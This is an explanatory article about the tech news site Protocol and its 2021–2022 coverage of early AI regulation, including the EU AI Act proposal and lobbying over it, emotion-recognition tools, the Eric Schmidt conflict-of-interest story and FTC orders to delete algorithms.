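# Protocol's coverage of early AI regulation, 2021–2022

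## What Protocol was and how it covered AI policy

Protocol was an American news website about the technology industry that published from February 2020 to November 2022, a period that included the first Western attempts to regulate artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, made companies delete algorithms built on data they should not have had. New York City passed a law on hiring software, and in October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Protocol wrote for the executives, engineers and officials who would have to work with such rules.

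Robert Allbritton, who then owned the political news outlet Politico, founded Protocol as a separate company. He wanted it to cover technology as Politico had covered Washington, reporting on a center of power from the inside, identifying the people involved, and writing for those who work there. The launch statement, quoted in *Protocol — think Politico, but for tech — launches into a crowded space* (Scire and Benton, 2020), said technology had become "a global power center akin to any nation's capital". The site went live on 5 February 2020 with a daily newsletter, *Source Code*. *Tech site Protocol to launch on Wednesday* (Roush, 2020) reported that more newsletters, special reports and live events would follow.

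In an announcement that Benton (2020) reprinted, executive editor Tim Grieve promised to "arm decision-makers in tech, business and public policy" with facts and analysis, "with no agenda". The phrase was partly a criticism of competitors, whose coverage Protocol described to advertisers as "too biased, too commoditized, and too broad". It also caused friction in the newsroom, according to Digiday's *‘Hug them close and punch them in the nose’*, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, including current and former staff. Grieve wanted to help business leaders understand a changing industry. He was less interested in aggressive investigations or what he considered opinionated reporting, and some of the journalists he had hired from established publications disagreed with him. Protocol recruited people for an investigative team and then shelved it.

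### Funding, growth and closure

Advertisers funded Protocol, and many of them came from the industry it covered. Before the launch, the company sought one launch sponsor for up to $1 million and asked sponsors of its coverage of single topics, including artificial intelligence, for up to $500,000. These asking prices come from a sales presentation that Digiday published in *Pitch deck*, and no one is known to have paid them. Allbritton planned to add subscriptions later, modeled on Politico Pro, the paid service for policy professionals that Grieve had once run.

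Protocol's managers postponed its planned subscriptions in April 2020, and in January 2022 its president, Bennett Richardson, was still calling them a long-term ambition. Richardson told Axios that advertising then supplied all of the site's revenue, a third of it from branded content, or material produced for an advertiser (*Protocol launches new expansion after Axel Springer takeover*, 2022). This gave Protocol an obvious reason to go easy on technology companies, but the former staff who criticised it to Digiday complained of other things, mainly Grieve's inexperience with technology reporting. The dependence on advertising did plainly hurt Protocol's finances.

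On 21 April 2020, eleven weeks after the launch, Protocol laid off 13 people. Ten of them appear to have been reporters and editors, out of about 25, according to CJR's *Protocol layoffs raise some troubling questions* (2020). Management blamed the pandemic. Benton found this odd, since publishers in far worse financial shape had chosen furloughs and temporary pay cuts, and most of Protocol's intended readers still had their jobs. The trouble may have started earlier. A person familiar with the site's development told Digiday that it was already clear in January and February, before the shutdowns, that advertising revenue would miss its first targets.

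The site recovered for a while. In 2021 the German publisher Axel Springer bought Politico and Protocol for about $1 billion, and Protocol lost its independence and became part of Politico Media Group. By January 2022 it had 40 people in the newsroom and 15 on the business side, and Richardson planned to add 25 more by the end of the year. He said 200,000 people were signed up for at least one of its eight newsletters, with readers divided about evenly between business, technology and policy. That figure calls for a little caution, because two people told Digiday that in its first months Protocol had bought a list of email addresses and automatically signed the owners up for *Source Code*. The new products planned included Protocol Policy, a newsletter on technology policy that would go out three times a week.

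Ten months later, the parent company decided to close Protocol. On 15 November 2022, Goli Sheikholeslami, the chief executive of Politico Media Group, told staff in a memo that "it did not make sense to continue operating Protocol as a standalone brand". Axios obtained the memo for *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter*. Her managers had also considered folding the site into another Axel Springer publication. The decision affected about 60 people. Darcy's *Protocol, the tech-news focused website, will shutter* cited people familiar with the matter, who said that technology companies had cut back their advertising and that the site was going to fall well short of its revenue goals again.

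Protocol stopped publishing on Thursday, 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its reporting on AI therefore dates almost entirely from a period when regulators were thinking about software built for one job, such as ranking applicants, recognising faces or setting loan terms. They were not yet dealing with chatbots that a hundred million people might use for any purpose.

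### Who covered AI, and what can still be read

Hayden Field covered artificial intelligence in Protocol's first months and had left for Morning Brew by August 2020, according to Ahmed (2020), in *Morning Brew hires Field as tech writer*. Emily Birnbaum covered technology policy before moving to Politico in spring 2021, judging by the dates in Roush (2022), *Bloomberg hires Birnbaum to cover tech lobbying and influence*. Ben Brody then took over the policy beat after covering subjects including antitrust and Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, at Bloomberg News. Roush (2021), in *Protocol hires Bloomberg’s Brody to cover tech policy*, gave his start date as Monday, 12 April 2021, nine days before the European Commission published its AI proposal. Kate Cox joined from Ars Technica as an editor on the policy team, according to Talking Biz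 News, in *Protocol hires Cox as editor on policy team*. Issie Lapowsky, previously a senior writer at Wired, was chief correspondent, according to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press.

These policy journalists all covered AI as one subject among many, while Kate Kaye specialized in it. She left Digiday in October 2021 to become Protocol's senior reporter for artificial intelligence and data (Ahmed, 2021, *Protocol taps Kaye as senior reporter*). She had already founded RedTail AI, a project to explain AI concepts and follow the ethical disputes around them. At Protocol she wrote about regulators who made companies delete their algorithms, software marketed as able to detect emotions, and money and influence in Washington. She has since become deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, where she works on data use and AI governance, according to her page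 at Tech Policy Press.

At least some of this work ran outside the policy pages. The web address of Kaye's best-known investigation places it in the enterprise section, which covered the software that businesses buy and sell. Tom Krazit had built the team there, and Whitmore (2026) wrote in *Tom Krazit Sells Runtime to The Stack, Assumes EIC Role* that public-relations veterans still regret its loss. The placement makes sense for the readers Protocol wanted, because companies that sell or use hiring software need to know about new rules just as they need to know about new competitors.

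The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public library of saved web pages, holds copies of Protocol articles. Other documents also quote Protocol, including a US senator's letter that quotes Kaye's reporting with footnotes. A fair amount survives for a site that closed at two days' notice, but the quotations include only what the person quoting needed.

### Bias, disparate impact and the force of a rule

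Most of the rules that Protocol's reporters covered were responses to algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. A face-recognition program that fails to match dark-skinned faces five times as often as light-skinned ones is biased in this sense, even if it is right 98 percent of the time overall. The term does not imply that a programmer intended the disparity or that anyone broke the law.

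The legal idea closest to algorithmic bias is disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement applied to everyone, but it shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that it had much to do with the work. The Court held the practice unlawful. An employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that the job really requires it, so one hiring program may be lawful while another with the same gap between groups is not. A program may also treat a group badly that no statute protects, and that group would have no disparate impact claim even though the program is biased.

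Binding law creates a legal duty and a penalty for ignoring it, while non-binding guidance is official advice that creates neither. If a city requires employers to test their hiring software and fines those who don't, that is binding law. If a government office publishes a paper recommending the same test, an employer can ignore it without penalty. But an agency can also use guidance to announce how it reads a binding statute, and a careful company will then treat the advice as a warning. Governments produced a great deal of both in 2021 and 2022, and the two are easy to confuse in a headline.

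### The Schmidt investigation

Some of Protocol's reporting was about the people who shape rules and spending plans. On 31 October 2022, two weeks before the closure announcement, the site published Kaye's article "Inside Eric Schmidt's push to profit from an AI cold war with China". Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government from 2018 to 2021.

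The commission drafted legislative language that later passed word for word and helped steer billions of dollars towards the AI industry, as Javers (2022) recounted in *Sen. Warren presses Defense Secretary about ex-Google CEO Schmidt's potential conflicts*. Its members called for doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

Kaye looked at who stood to receive such money. Her main findings reappear in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin from Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in companies that won multimillion-dollar federal contracts, and some of the investments and awards dated from his time as chair of the AI commission. The US Air Force had selected one of these companies, Rebellion Defense, to receive up to $950 million in contracts for a system that uses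 AI and data analysis to send tailored information to forces on the battlefield. A company can receive far less than this maximum. Another of the companies, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt was still chair. Warren also relied on Protocol when she wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies.

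A week before Protocol's article, the business broadcaster CNBC had reported that Schmidt made more than 50 investments in AI companies, personally or through his firms, while he led the commission. Kaye added the contracts, and Warren cited Protocol for them. Protocol relied on advertising and had dropped its investigative team in its first months, so it is a little surprising that it published this article, which Kaye reported as part of a regular beat.

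Schmidt's spokesperson told CNBC that he had followed all the rules. The statement was a response to the October report that Newsio reposted, and it came before Kaye's article was published. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or done anything unlawful. The commission was designed as an outside group of people from the industry, and its other members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services. A government that wants advice from people who understand AI will have trouble finding many with no financial stake in it. Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, nevertheless told CNBC that the investments were "absolutely" a conflict of interest.

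Both positions can be correct, because the law is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Federal rules forbid such advisers to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that affects their finances. A vote on one company's contract is clearly a particular matter. Advice that the country should spend more on AI is much harder to classify as one, even when the adviser owns a good part of the industry that would get the money. Disclosure was also a weak point. Schmidt had told the government about his investment in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI, but the public learned only later how it overlapped with his work on the boards.

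Warren sent Austin ten questions in a letter dated 13 December 2022, almost four weeks after Protocol stopped publishing. Among other things, she asked whether the Pentagon had received any information about Innovation Endeavors' stakes in current or prospective contractors, and whether Schmidt had obtained any waivers from the ethics rules. She also promoted her bill to hold advisers like Schmidt to the same ethics laws as other federal employees and require agencies to publish recusals.

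A later report complicates the China part of Kaye's headline. Schmidt had argued for years that Chinese AI was a strategic threat to the United States, and according to Protocol, he stood to profit from that rivalry. The Tech Transparency Project, another watchdog group, found in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that he had also pursued personal and business connections with that industry.

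## The EU's 2021 proposal to regulate AI by risk, and the lobbying over it

No Protocol article about the European Commission's AI proposal, or the lobbying over it, has been found. Politico, which then had the same owner as Protocol, published a leaked draft about a week before the official release, according to kolaja.eu's *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence* (2021). The Commission, which drafts EU laws, released the official text on 21 April 2021, the same week that the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies about biased algorithms. The Commission had changed the fines, among other things, since the leaked version, according to A&O Shearman's *Key provisions of the Draft AI Regulation*.

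The European Commission proposed risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It had also considered a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, and requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. Most respondents to its public consultation favored the risk-based approach. According to the memorandum that opens the Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), its internal review board gave the plan's impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. The board approved a heavily revised version on 21 March 2021, a month before the proposal was published.

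### From banned uses to unregulated ones

The Commission proposed banning four practices. The first two bans covered selling or using systems that influence people subliminally, or that exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The third barred public authorities from social scoring, which meant rating people's trustworthiness from their behavior and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The fourth barred police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, mostly cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, unless one of three exceptions applied.

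The proposal's next tier after the bans was high-risk systems, which companies could sell if they met a set of requirements. Some were safety components of products that already needed outside inspection, such as medical devices. The others had uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing. A company selling a high-risk system had to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, give customers proper instructions, make sure a person could oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure. After the sale, the company had to keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents to regulators.

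A third group of duties concerned transparency. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, when software was detecting their emotions or categorizing them by biometric data, and when a realistic image or recording was a deepfake. These duties could also apply to high-risk systems. The Commission proposed only voluntary codes of conduct for everything else. Companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to 6 percent of their global revenue, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The maximum under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is 4 percent.

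The proposal covers a program that ranks job applicants, sold by a company in Ohio to an employer in Munich, because someone in the EU uses its output. The program does nothing on the banned list, so the company may sell it, but it is high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment. Before the first sale, the company has to examine its training data for possible bias, document how the program works, and build it so that a recruiter can overrule a ranking. It then checks its own compliance and enters the program in a public EU database. The employer has to follow the instructions and oversee the results. If the program also interviews applicants by chat, they must be told that they are talking to a machine. The company has no new duties if it sells the same employer a spam filter.

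The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the supplier's total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. The employer would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The company's assessment of its own system looks like the weakest step. Of the uses listed in Annex III, the draft required an outside assessor only for remote biometric identification, whereas New York City's hiring law requires an independent audit. The Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up, and it relied on regulators to catch bad systems once they were on the market.

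### Too costly, or too full of holes

Critics from the industry side objected to the cost. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up the think tank's board members before believing the estimate. That is sensible advice, but who sits on the board does not show that the estimate was wrong. A better reason to doubt it is that the total depends on how many systems count as high-risk, and the Commission intended Annex III to be short. The same think tank's explainer, *The Artificial Intelligence Act* (Mueller, 2021), called the proposal "sweeping" and stressed that it reached any AI system that touched the single market, though most of those systems would have had few duties or none.

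Civil-rights groups worried more about gaps in the bans, and the clearest example was face recognition. Police could still scan crowds in real time to find missing children and other victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. The last exception covered any offense on the European arrest warrant's list, which includes fraud and product piracy as well as murder, if it carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police would need permission from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they could start scanning and ask afterwards.

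Limiting the ban to "real-time" use left a larger gap. Police who recorded a demonstration and ran the footage through face recognition the next day would be using a high-risk system, not a banned one. The ban also applied only to law enforcement, so it did not cover shops that scanned their customers. The one real safeguard was that the exceptions would apply only in countries that passed a law to allow them.

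The other bans were narrow too. For example, a program that used subliminal techniques to take people's money would not have been banned unless it also harmed them physically or psychologically. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought that different rules for different levels of risk made sense, but found that some provisions had surprising legal implications. An analysis for Brookings, a Washington think tank, praised the proposal's structure but complained that it "leaves Big Tech virtually unscathed". Annex III did not mention the systems that choose what people see on social media or those that target advertising.

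The Commission told both camps that people would not adopt technology they distrusted. "Trust is a must, not a nice to have", said Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). Officials also argued that some member states were already considering their own AI laws, and that companies would rather follow one set of rules than many. They also hoped to have influence abroad. Kahn (2021), in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact*, thought the rules could become a de facto standard for much of the world.

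The single-market argument is the strongest of these because it holds even if the rules do not increase public trust. It does not establish how strict the shared rules should be.

### General-purpose AI and the lobbying of 2022

The Commission sorted systems by their intended purpose, which it defined as the use the provider described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This suits a program that ranks job applicants, because the company has to tell customers what it is for, but it does not suit general-purpose AI, which can serve many tasks. The same language model can be used to write poems or to screen job applicants. If its developer states no purpose, nothing in Annex III applies to it, and the duties fall on whichever company later turns it into a hiring tool.

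Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared covering these systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The difficulty arose because the Act was based on product-safety law, under which an inspector can check whether a toy or a lift is safe for its normal use. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may be unable to examine the training data, even though the law makes the firm responsible for that data.

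National governments took up the regulation of general-purpose AI systems well before ChatGPT. They negotiate in the Council of the European Union, whose presidency passes to a different country every six months. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), drafted by Slovenia, would not have applied the Act to general-purpose systems merely because they were on the market. But France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, proposed in May that developers whose general-purpose systems could end up in high-risk uses should themselves meet several of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management and data.

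The large technology companies fought this. In the summer of 2022 Google sent the offices of EU commissioners a paper arguing that general-purpose systems could not be high-risk in themselves because they were "purpose neutral", meaning that nobody intended them for a specific purpose. Google added that putting them in the high-risk tier could harm consumers and hamper innovation, according to Time. Microsoft's position was similar. The statement that general-purpose AI did not need its own section in the Act came from an open letter by Microsoft, according to the business news site PYMNTS, but Time attributed it to an industry group that Microsoft belongs to.

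Google was right that, under the Commission's draft, a system without an intended purpose fell outside the high-risk tier. But the French government was proposing to change the draft because of that result, so Google was assuming the rule that was in dispute. The companies' better argument was that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, while an employer who ranks applicants with it knows what is at stake. That is a reason to give the employer duties, but it doesn't excuse the developer from those that only a developer can carry out, such as checking the training data.

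The Council adopted its position in December 2022, less than three weeks after Protocol closed. It accepted that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide later how to apply them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes this to an intense push by the companies to move responsibility to "downstream deployers", the businesses that use their models. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the sequence of events fits its explanation but doesn't prove it. Ministers may have found the question too hard. PYMNTS noted that no data on lobbying in the Council are available, so the companies' meetings with national governments can't be counted.

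Many of the lobbying papers became public only in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Google's papers through freedom-of-information requests. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) described a "fierce" campaign against including general-purpose AI. In 2022, a Protocol reporter could have written about the French text but would have needed a leak to quote what Google had told the commissioners.

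In April 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject famous, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organizations replied to the companies, arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks of its own and should not be exempt. Their brief, which 57 people and institutions signed, called for regulating a model throughout its life cycle, including its original developer's work. The Mozilla Foundation, which took part, said the Commission's first draft had "effectively exempted" these developers from several requirements.

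Negotiators agreed on the final Act in December 2023 and included a separate section on general-purpose AI, which the letter to the Council had called unnecessary. Google kept its models out of the high-risk tier, but this section still covers them. It requires developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe these provisions as a departure from the product-safety framework of the rest of the Act.

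### Emotion detection on sales calls and in classrooms

In April 2022, a year after the proposal, Kate Kaye wrote two articles for Protocol about software said to detect emotions. In the first, she reported that Zoom planned to add the technology to its video calls, initially to help sales teams, as Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform* (2022) recounted. Zoom (2022) had just announced a product that analyzes sales conversations. The campaign group Fight for the Future cited Protocol in an open letter urging Zoom to stop. More than 25 rights organizations eventually made the same demand, according to Protocol's July follow-up, quoted in EPIC's *Amid debate, Microsoft and Google continue to use emotion-detection AI, with limits* (2022).

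The second article, Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022), was about a partnership between the chipmaker Intel and Classroom Technologies, whose virtual-school software, Class, runs on top of Zoom. Intel claimed that its system could tell whether students were bored, distracted or confused from their faces and what they were working on. To train it, researchers filmed students in real lessons and hired psychologists to label the emotions they saw. The researchers kept an example only when at least two of three labelers agreed. Four days after publication, Intel added that the project was a proof of concept, with no near-term plans for a product.

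Kaye's classroom article does not mention the AI Act or the European Union. That is understandable, since the companies and most of the people she interviewed were American, but the draft Act would have applied to either product if a European customer used it.

The draft would have done little about them. It defined emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Zoom's existing tools worked from text transcripts of calls, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation report carried by TheBlaze, so they probably fell outside the definition. eWeek's *Uniphore Rolls Out Conversational AI for Sales* describes a rival product that combined computer vision with analysis of tone of voice. That product would probably have fallen inside the definition, but the business using it would only have had to tell the people on the call that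 it was in use. If a manager also used such a tool to evaluate the sales staff, it could have become a high-risk system, because Annex III included software for monitoring workers' performance, but the customer would still have received only the notice.

How the proposal treated Intel's classroom system depended on what Intel said it was for. Annex III covered software intended for assessing students. Sinem Aslan, an Intel research scientist, told Kaye that the aim was to coach teachers, not to penalize students. Under that description, the system would have needed only a notice. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, pointed out in the same article that a teacher or administrator could use it to judge students anyway. She was talking about Intel, but her point is also a good objection to classifying systems by intended purpose. Vendors also choose their own descriptions.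 The chief executive of Sybill, another sales software company, told Raconteur that its product was "behaviour AI" and not emotion AI.

Putting the Intel system in the high-risk tier might not have helped much either. High-risk systems have to be accurate, but Intel's researchers judged theirs by how useful it was and how far a teacher could trust it, not by whether it matched what students felt. Its readings could perfectly match those of psychologists watching a video and still be wrong about a student who looks bored while listening hard. Marda and Jakubowska, who campaign against the technology, cite a 2019 review of more than a thousand papers that found no reliable link between facial expressions and inner emotional states. If that is right, documentation and oversight cannot fix the product, and a ban makes more sense.

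The European Parliament was slow to support a ban on emotion recognition. Its draft report of April 2022, the month of Kaye's articles, added a prohibition on predictive policing of individuals, but the digital-rights group Access Now complained that other harmful practices were missing. By June 2023 the Parliament had added emotion recognition in schools and workplaces to the banned list. Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence Act restrictions mean make or break* (2023) reported that this dismayed some start-ups. The final Act keeps the ban, with an exception for medical and safety uses.

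Under the final Act, a European school or university could not use Intel's system to spot bored students, even to help them. The HKS Student Policy Review points out that the Act does not prohibit emotion recognition for marketing, so software on a sales call may read the customer's face, although an employer may not use it to read its own salesperson's. Police and migration authorities may also use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*. The Act's definition of emotion recognition does not cover analysis of a written transcript.

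The workplace ban has applied since February 2025, and the trade magazine EmEx found it unchanged after the amendment of July 2026. Companies are still interested in working out how employees feel. EmEx cites an August 2026 *Financial Times* report that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta all hold patent filings on ways to do so. The Irish Times (2026) cautioned that most patents never become products.

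### Where the Act stands

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. In 2025, more than 100 companies asked for a delay, which the Commission refused, as reported in *EU sticks to timetable for AI Act*. By that November, the Commission was considering softer rules after complaints from large technology companies and the US government, according to *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025). SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, calculated that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million that year on influencing EU technology rules.

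The companies got much of the delay they wanted. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start that August. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. The Ohio company with the hiring program has another year to meet the duties the Commission spelled out in April 2021.

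## The Federal Trade Commission on biased algorithms and the deletion of models

On 19 April 2021, two days before the European Commission released its draft AI regulation, the Federal Trade Commission published a blog post by one of its attorneys, Elisa Jillson. The United States had no comparable proposal, but Jillson argued that three laws the FTC already enforced, the newest passed in 1974, could apply to a biased algorithm. She told companies to hold themselves accountable "or be ready for the FTC to do it for you".

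In *Well, AI got quite the talking to this week*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Wood (2021) that the Europeans had proposed specific duties for each kind of AI, while the FTC planned to use its "amorphous preexisting authority". An agency with that sort of authority can start work at once, but companies have to guess what it will object to.

### What the old laws cover

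Two of the three laws Jillson discussed are narrow in scope. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies in some cases where a company uses an algorithm to deny someone a job, housing, credit or insurance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. The third, Section 5 of the FTC Act, bans unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. Jillson wrote that this "would include the sale or use of – for example – racially biased algorithms".

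Deception concerns what a company tells its customers. In Jillson's example, a developer promises employers "100% unbiased hiring decisions" after building its software with data that lacked racial or gender diversity. The FTC would have to show that the claim misled reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice, but it would not have to decide what makes a hiring algorithm fair. Calo compared such a case to one against a company that exaggerates what a vitamin supplement can do.

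A practice can be unfair even if the company has told no lies. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Jillson's example was a model that considers race, religion and sex to find likely buyers, resulting in what she called digital redlining.

Suppose an electricity supplier uses such a model to decide who sees an advertisement for a plan that costs $300 a year less, and the model rarely picks Black households. The injury is substantial, because thousands of families each overpay by $300 a year. They can't easily avoid it, since they have never heard of the cheaper plan. The supplier could reply that targeting cuts its advertising costs and lets it charge everyone less. But if a model that ignored race sold nearly as many contracts, the benefit of using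 race would be small, and the FTC would probably win. A supplier that also listed the plan on its home page would have a better defense, because customers could have found it there.

The three conditions do not require the FTC to prove that anyone meant to exclude Black customers. That made unfairness useful against algorithmic bias, which is often unintended. It also brought Section 5 close to disparate impact, which is why the FTC's later leaders attacked this use of it.

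Jillson advised companies to test their algorithms for discrimination before using them and periodically afterwards. She also suggested publishing independent audits or opening data to outsiders. In support, she cited a health-care algorithm whose racial bias was discovered only because an academic hospital had given its data to independent researchers.

### Protocol's first report and Slaughter's argument

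Protocol reported on the post within a day. Slashdot's *FTC Issues Stern Warning* (2021) reproduced a passage of the article, in which Protocol connected Jillson's warning to Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair. Slaughter had recently told Protocol that she wanted the agency's enforcement to "continue and sharpen" as part of a "very large national task of being anti-racist". The interview was Protocol's main contribution because it gave readers reason to think the warning had support at the top of the agency.

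Robertson's *FTC warns it could crack down on biased AI*, in The Verge, credited Protocol with pointing out that Slaughter had called algorithmic bias "an economic justice issue". She had been making that case for more than a year. In her UCLA speech *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2020), Slaughter moved from the known dangers of algorithms in criminal justice to their effects on people's economic lives. She saw mounting evidence of harm in employment, credit, health care and housing, and said the FTC could use its unfairness authority "to target algorithmic injustice", according to CDIA's summary. She said discriminatory results continued even though companies might not set out to discriminate.

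In August 2021, Slaughter, Kopec and Batal expanded the speech into a long paper, *Algorithms and Economic Justice*. They argued that the harms often fall hardest on historically disadvantaged people, especially Black Americans. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Decisions and Their Human Consequences*, Slaughter wanted the FTC to combine old and new tools.

Jillson's post was still non-binding guidance. EPIC, a privacy group, overstated its legal weight by reporting it as an FTC announcement that selling or using racially biased algorithms violates the FTC Act. Companies must obey the statutes, but a court need not accept a staff attorney's reading of them. In The Conversation's *FTC warns the AI industry* (2021), Calo wrote that FTC staff "generally don't go rogue" and took the post's blunt language as a sign of wider support inside the agency. Slaughter's interview with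 Protocol suggests that he was right.

Calo was less sure that the FTC could carry out the threat. The agency had too few staff, especially technologists, and the Supreme Court had just restricted its power to recover money for consumers in court. Wood cited the Volkswagen emissions case, in which the FTC had won nearly $10 billion for the people and agencies harmed. The FTC could still issue other kinds of orders, and in two privacy cases it had already ordered companies to destroy their algorithms.

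### Kaye on algorithmic disgorgement

Kate Kaye's March 2022 article "The FTC's new enforcement weapon spells death for algorithms" described algorithmic disgorgement, an order that a company delete models or algorithms built with wrongly obtained data. She explained that the FTC had previously made companies disgorge, or give up, money they had earned by deception. Kaye argued that deletion orders affect a company more directly, because its algorithms are intellectual property and often the source of its revenue.

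Protocol's article covered a new settlement between the FTC and WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. WW had marketed a weight-loss app, Kurbo, to children as young as eight and had allegedly collected their personal and health information without their parents' permission. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms*, citing Protocol, reported that the FTC made WW pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms or AI models built with it.

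The FTC had first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that misrepresented how it would use information gathered through a Facebook app. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from that information. The next case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. According to the FTC, the company had misled users about their control over face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. It had also used customers' pictures to train its face-recognition software. The settlement required it to delete the models as well as the photos.

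Digiday, where Kaye then worked, had covered both cases in 2021. Slaughter said in Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* that she wanted remedies aimed at the incentives that lead companies to break the law. If a company has to delete only the photos, it keeps the valuable algorithms it built from them. Rohit Chopra, another commissioner, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction", because the FTC's earlier settlements with Facebook and YouTube had let those companies keep their algorithms.

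By March 2022 the FTC had used the remedy three times, and Kaye wrote that it "could become a more routine approach". Pam Dixon, executive director of the World Privacy Forum, which Kaye later joined, had not been certain that the Cambridge Analytica order would start a pattern. After the WW settlement, she told Protocol that such orders were "definitely now to be expected" wherever applicable.

Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, pointed out that the WW case rested on a law that explicitly protects children's data. In the comment that EPIC reposted, he said that a similar law for everyone would let the FTC do the same for adults. Without one, the agency generally had to show that a company had deceived its users or treated them unfairly. Everalbum had made false promises about its users' photos, but the FTC would have found it much harder to act against a company that collected the same photos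 under an honest but unreadable privacy policy.

### Can a company remove one person's data from a model?

The blogger Nick Heer raised a practical objection in Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms*. Some of the photos that Everalbum should have deleted might have helped train models that served all its users, and he could not see how the company could remove those photos from a model without returning it to an earlier state.

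Heer was right about the technology. During training, each photo slightly changes many of the model's numerical settings, and later photos change the same settings again, so no part of the finished model contains only one person's contribution. Researchers have worked on methods of "unlearning", but the dependable way to remove a photo's influence is to retrain the model without it.

The FTC's orders avoid the problem by requiring the company to delete the whole model. This requirement is simple but harsh, because the company also loses what the model learned from data it had every right to use. The orders leave room for dispute about what counts as part of the model, because companies copy models, adapt them and build them into other products. The Quint noted that none of the three orders explained in much detail how to delete the models. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone but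 will have trouble proving that no copy or adapted version remains elsewhere.

Heer praised Kaye's reporting but called the headline "ridiculous", because her article explained that "algorithm" can mean any piece of code that makes software do something. The FTC was threatening only particular models made from particular data. Even in the WW case, the company could build a new model by using the same training method on data it had collected lawfully.

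### Whether deletion became standard

Kaye's forecast held up well for about two years. The law firm Mintz (2023) wrote in July 2023 that the FTC had used algorithmic disgorgement repeatedly since 2019. In May 2023 the agency ordered Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully. That month it also required Edmodo, an education company, to delete models built with children's data collected without their parents' consent. Chopra had complained to the Senate in April 2021 that the agency was unwilling to hold large firms to account, and the Ring order partly answered that complaint.

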